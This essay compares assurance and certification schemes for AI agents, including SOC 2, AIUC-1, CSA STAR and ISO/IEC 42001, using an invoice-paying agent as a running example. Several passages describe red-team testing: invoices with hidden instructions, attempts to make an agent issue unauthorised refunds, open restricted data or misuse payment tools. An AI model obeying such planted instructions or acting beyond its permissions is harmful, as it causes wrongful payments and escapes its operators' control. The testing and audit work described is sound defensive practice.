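Companies that buy agents want some assurance before inspectors have any results to report, and several organisations already sell it. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certification for AI systems and agents. AIUC is a start-up that also insures them. Accountants disagree about whether agents need their own criteria or whether the existing criteria are enough if auditors collect different evidence.

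### The case for keeping the existing criteria

Most existing criteria specify a result, but not who or what must produce it. An agent that pays $1,320 for a $1,200 order fails SOC 2's processing integrity criteria, as would a clerk or a program that made the same error. Auditors need a larger sample to test the agent than to test a program, but the criteria are the same. A criterion that mentioned language models would add nothing to the finding and might be out of date in two years.

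The AICPA has mostly taken this view of SOC reports. Its session *Future-Proofing SOC Examinations* teaches accountants to fit AI into SOC 1 and SOC 2 work, and its October draft criteria keep the SOC 2 framework. According to Umesh, the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds requirements where they are most needed. New points of focus address AI, including data poisoning (planting bad data for a model to learn from), training data management and disclosure of AI-generated outputs. The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.

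CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that presents accountants as the right people to give assurance on AI, and Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* makes the same argument. Audit firms have an interest in this position because it lets them sell a service they already know how to provide. But buyers benefit too, because an accountant who signs a SOC report has to follow independence rules and undergo peer review, whereas anyone setting up a new scheme has to create such safeguards from scratch.

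### The case for new criteria

Joe Sigman of Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in IT compliance, argues in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the established AI frameworks predate the wide use of agents. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before anyone sees the output, and its behaviour changes with its surroundings, so a single risk assessment soon goes out of date. The accounting firm Sensiba makes a similar case. Both firms earn money from the new scheme by auditing against AIUC's criteria, although Schellman also sells SOC 2 and ISO work.

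A stronger argument than novelty for writing criteria specific to agents is that existing criteria may not lead different practitioners to similar conclusions, as the IAASB requires. Suppose two service auditors examine the same invoice agent under the SOC 2 Security criteria. One sends it invoices with hidden instructions, and the other tests passwords and backups. Both could conclude that the vendor met its security commitments, even if the agent would obey hidden instructions that neither auditor sent. A written requirement to attack the agent would remove most of the difference between their tests.

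The two sides are less opposed than they seem. The AICPA supports both by revising SOC 2 and working with AIUC. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, that the board's technology-neutral approach to AI was appropriate, and asked for a short annex on agents and three small amendments.

Supporters and opponents of new criteria still disagree about whether the agent-specific tests should be compulsory. The current SOC 2 criteria don't require a vendor to address every point of focus, and if that doesn't change, a test for hidden instructions will remain optional. That test should be compulsory for an agent that can move money, so the case for new criteria is better on this point. The existing criteria seem adequate for error rates, approvals and software changes, where the problem is that auditors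 may collect too little evidence.

### The AICPA and AIUC certification

The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a certification from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. The SOC 2 part examines the vendor's controls, and AIUC-1 adds tests of how the agent behaves. Bramwell reports that the AICPA and AIUC call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

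ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with a certified agent, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1. They fall into six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Which controls apply depends on what the agent can do, so two certified agents may have met different ones.

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman:

1. The vendor chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest.
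2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and helps the vendor fix any gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for invented answers, hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs.
4. An outside firm that AIUC has accredited audits the evidence.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The vendor also gets a report of about 100 pages, according to the notes for the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and Schellman. The evidence comes from attacks on the agent, reviews of its code and the vendor's written policies. But the security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

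KPMG (2026) ran more than 900 tests on its own agent platform, aIQ Capture. If an agent passed 900 independent tests, spread evenly over nine kinds of risk, the results would rule out failure rates above about 3% for each kind, with 95% confidence for each, but only for attacks like the ones tested. They would not limit the error rate on ordinary invoices.

AIUC gives the FSB an example close to the invoice agent, in which an agent might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, limits on its transactions and a record of each tool call. Human approval is an optional supplementary control. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its task. The resulting report gives the pass mark, the failures, the fixes and the results of retesting.

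Such a test would probably detect an invoice agent that will pay an unapproved supplier, but it would probably miss the $120 overpayments for delivery, because the agent stays within its limit and uses a permitted tool to pay an approved supplier.

### How long the certificate stays true

Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. These tests are far more frequent than yearly SOC 2 reports. But if the vendor replaced the model the day after a test, the invoice agent could handle about 100,000 invoices before the next test.

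AIUC has suggested that financial institutions reassess an agent after changes such as a new model, prompt, tool or permission, growth in volume, a different mix of data, a near miss or a newly discovered capability. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the parts a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is hard to show for a new model, which could affect everything the agent does. These are recommendations to banks and insurers, and a client shouldn't assume that each such change suspends a vendor's certificate.

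According to the podcast notes, the standard is also updated quarterly, so certificates from January and October may rest on different requirements. In its advice to the FSB, AIUC recommends recording which version of the criteria an assessment used.

Even when nothing has changed, the certificate may cover a different deployment from the one in use. Sigman describes AIUC-1 as an assessment of a specific deployment, but if the vendor applies, the assessment covers the deployment the vendor submitted. The invoice company, however, has written its own prompt and connected the agent to its own payments system. AIUC accepts this limitation. It told the FSB that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a client has configured and controlled the agent properly. It also distinguishes certification, which shows that something met a list of criteria, from assurance about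 one deployment in its actual setting.

Zeltser adds that the standard does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose what to submit as an agent and how many of its tools and data sources to include. Buyers should ask exactly what the auditor examined, down to the version of the model, and treat a vague answer as a sign that the certificate won't cover the product they will use. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

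### Who pays, and who insures

The vendor pays for its certificate and chooses its auditor. This is normal in assurance, since companies also pay for their SOC reports and for the audits of their accounts.

AIUC's position is less common because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

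The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much AIUC earns and how much it could lose. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring an agent, and would bear $1 million of the cost if it failed badly. If a doubtful agent is 2 percentage points more likely to fail than AIUC assumed when setting its prices, the extra expected loss is $20,000, and certifying it is still profitable. At 10 points the extra expected loss is $100,000, and AIUC should refuse. With these invented figures, insurance would deter AIUC from certifying bad agents but not slightly doubtful ones. The deterrent is also weaker if other insurers carry most of the loss, and it disappears for harms that the policy excludes.

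Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are almost no past claims for agents. The podcast's topics included "synthetic loss data", or simulated losses. Until real claims accumulate, a policy's price mainly reflects the insurer's model of the risk, so a low premium isn't independent evidence that an agent is safe.

AIUC also helps vendors fix their agents before it tests them. This may well improve the agents, but it creates the same problem as overusing a regression set. If the tests resemble the gaps AIUC has just helped to close, the results will overstate how well the agent copes with anything else. There is some check on the auditors, since Sensiba's accreditation is only provisional until it completes a "witness audit", in which the accrediting body watches it work.

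AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the FSB and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If one company's tests miss a fault, every agent it certifies could have that fault.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, assesses AI mainly through controls. The first version of its AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including access management, model security and the supply chain. Companies use its STAR for AI programme to publish how they meet these objectives. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. Level 2 also requires an outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

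A Level 1 entry isn't assurance in the auditing sense, because no independent practitioner has reached a conclusion. It can still be useful to the invoice company's auditors. If the vendor states publicly that it tests every model before release, the auditors can ask for the results. But the questionnaire answers describe the vendor's controls on the day the vendor wrote them, and a reader can't tell from the questionnaire whether the agent has changed since.

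In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its STAR registry so that buyers could identify providers with safe, secure and reliable agents. Buyers could mistake a certificate for one agent for assurance about everything its provider sells. For example, if a vendor is listed because its customer service agent is certified, a buyer might assume that its invoice agent had passed too. The listing also isn't an independent endorsement of AIUC-1, because the Alliance helped to develop the standard, according to Schellman.

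### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide which controls it needs, monitor the results and correct problems. A certification body audits the management system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

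A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), addresses the quality of those audits by setting requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bar a certification body from consulting on the management systems it certifies. AIUC's scheme does not separate fixing gaps from issuing certificates in this way. Independent accreditation bodies oversee ISO certifiers, while AIUC accredits its own auditors.

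The ISO certificate is therefore more independent than AIUC's, but it gives less direct evidence about an agent. As the AI vendor Fini puts it, AIUC-1 certifies the agent as a product, whereas the other schemes cover it only through the organization that builds it. An invoice agent could mishandle 5% of invoices and its vendor could still conform to ISO/IEC 42001, provided the vendor had a working procedure for finding and reducing errors.

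A management system can handle change better than a test of one version, because it includes the procedure for approving the next version. If the vendor replaces the model on 15 November, the certificate is still evidence that the vendor has a process for such changes, but not that the vendor followed it this time or that the new model works. The certificate also covers only the part of the business that the company placed within its management system, which may not include the invoice agent.

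### AI Assurance Levels

The most demanding proposal, by Brundage and colleagues, is for companies that develop the most capable models. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the developer tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels they can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At Level 4, they could rule out material deception by the developer.

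Level 1 is the highest level anyone reaches now, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader review of the company, and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. A buyer who sees "independently audited" should therefore ask at what level, just as readers of other assurance reports ask whether the assurance is limited or reasonable.

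The proposal is stricter about change than the other schemes. Every finding would come with the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically once an important one no longer held. Slow-moving matters, such as governance, would get periodic deep reviews. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and software would monitor settings and behaviour for changes.

The invoice company could adopt the same rule without waiting for the proposal. Its auditors could write: "The agent mishandles at most 1% of invoices, as long as it uses this model version and prompt and no more than 2% of invoices have unfamiliar layouts." If the company bought a competitor and the share of unfamiliar layouts rose to 20%, it would be clear that the conclusion no longer applied.

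Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. They suggest urgent work on ways to pay auditors without relying on the company being audited, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Two of the many authors work for AIUC, whose scheme is already on the market, so the proposal isn't wholly independent of that scheme.

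An audit of this kind would help most with the model company, the part of the invoice agent that the vendor's SOC 2 report carves out. It would not cover the invoice company's prompt, tools or payments.

| Scheme | What it mainly examines | What happens after a change | What a reader might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA and AIUC | The vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour | Tests at least every three months, and a new certificate each year | The agent behaves the same with the client's prompt and tools |
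| STAR for AI | Controls, as the company describes them at Level 1 | The company updates its entry | Every product from a listed provider has passed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42006 | The management system | Yearly surveillance audits | A well-run vendor has an accurate agent |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | The developer's systems and organisation | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail | An audited model makes a safe agent |

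### Uptake and results

Companies have started to buy AIUC-1 certificates. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice AI company to hold one with insurance, and KPMG says it is the first of the Big Four to hold one. In November BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These claims suggest that certified agents are still uncommon, although companies tend to advertise being first. BSI, the British standards organisation, now sells AIUC certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) in competition with Schellman and Sensiba.

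No published study appears to show that certified agents fail less often than others. Even if they did, certification might not be the cause. It might force vendors to find and fix faults, but careful vendors may also be the ones who apply. If AIUC insures only certified agents, its insurance claims can't show whether certification reduces failures, because there would be no uncertified agents for comparison.

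AIUC could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. Before it helps a vendor fix anything, it could run the agent on tests that the vendor never sees, then run a similar hidden set after certification. If the failure rate on a particular attack fell from 10% to 2%, the process would have improved the agent. An outside researcher could then follow certified and uncertified agents doing similar work to see whether the improvement lasted.

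### A decision for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent took over from the clerks in January, the vendor replaced its model on 15 November, and the company's year ends on 31 December. The vendor's SOC 2 report covers the period to 30 September. The vendor also has an AIUC-1 certificate dated 1 September, so its next technical tests were due by 1 December. The auditors have to decide what to do with each conclusion they have already reached.

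| Existing conclusion | Decision | Reason and further work |
|---|---|---|
| Controls over payroll and sales work | Keep | The agent can't write to those systems, according to their own lists of accounts and connections |
| The matching program compares documents correctly | Keep | The general controls still work, and nobody has changed the program or its settings |
| An invoice that passes the match is one the company owes | Replace | The agent now chooses the order. Check a sample against the original documents |
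| The company approves and tests program changes | Keep after extra tests | Last year's tests covered only code. Test changes to the prompt, tools and model too |
| Access rights suit people's jobs | Keep after extra tests | Compare the agent's permissions with those it used, and attempt a forbidden payment in a test copy |
| Clerks resolve exceptions properly | Replace | Clerks no longer do this. Test the agent on each kind of exception |
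| A supervisor reviews payments before release | Replace | A manager now approves only those above $10,000. Match approvals to bank records, and include some faulty requests |
| Nobody both prepares and releases a payment | Replace | The agent does both. Test the bank's payment limits and the separate control over suppliers' bank details |
| The monthly budget review works | Keep, for large errors only | It can't detect small errors that the agent repeats |
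| Invoice processing is low risk | Replace | The rating described the matching program and the clerks |
| The vendor's access and change controls work | Keep after extra tests | The SOC 2 report ended three months before year-end. Ask what changed, and test the change of model |
| The agent resists attacks | Keep after extra tests | The certificate predates the new model. Get the latest test results, and repeat the main attacks with the company's own prompt and tools |

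The size of the main sample depends on which errors the agent could make. The auditors' tolerable misstatement for supplier payments is $1.4 million. After 300 clean tests, up to 4,000 of the year's invoices could still be wrong. If the only errors were $120 overpayments, they would come to $480,000, and the sample would be large enough. But if the agent paid invoices the company didn't owe, averaging $1,200 each, the total could reach $4.8 million.

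To keep that second total below $1.4 million, the auditors have to rule out more than 1,167 such invoices a year, a rate of 0.29%. That takes 1,026 tests without a failure. If one of the 1,026 invoices were false, the upper limit would rise to about $2.2 million, and they would have to extend the sample to about 1,600 with no further failures. They should check the largest payments individually, because the calculation assumes that the wrong payments are of average size.

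A random sample from the whole year covers both models in proportion to the invoices each handled, which suits the opinion on the accounts. The opinion on internal control is as of 31 December, so the auditors also need a separate sample of payments made after 15 November. At ten minutes per invoice, the 1,026 checks would take about 171 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time.
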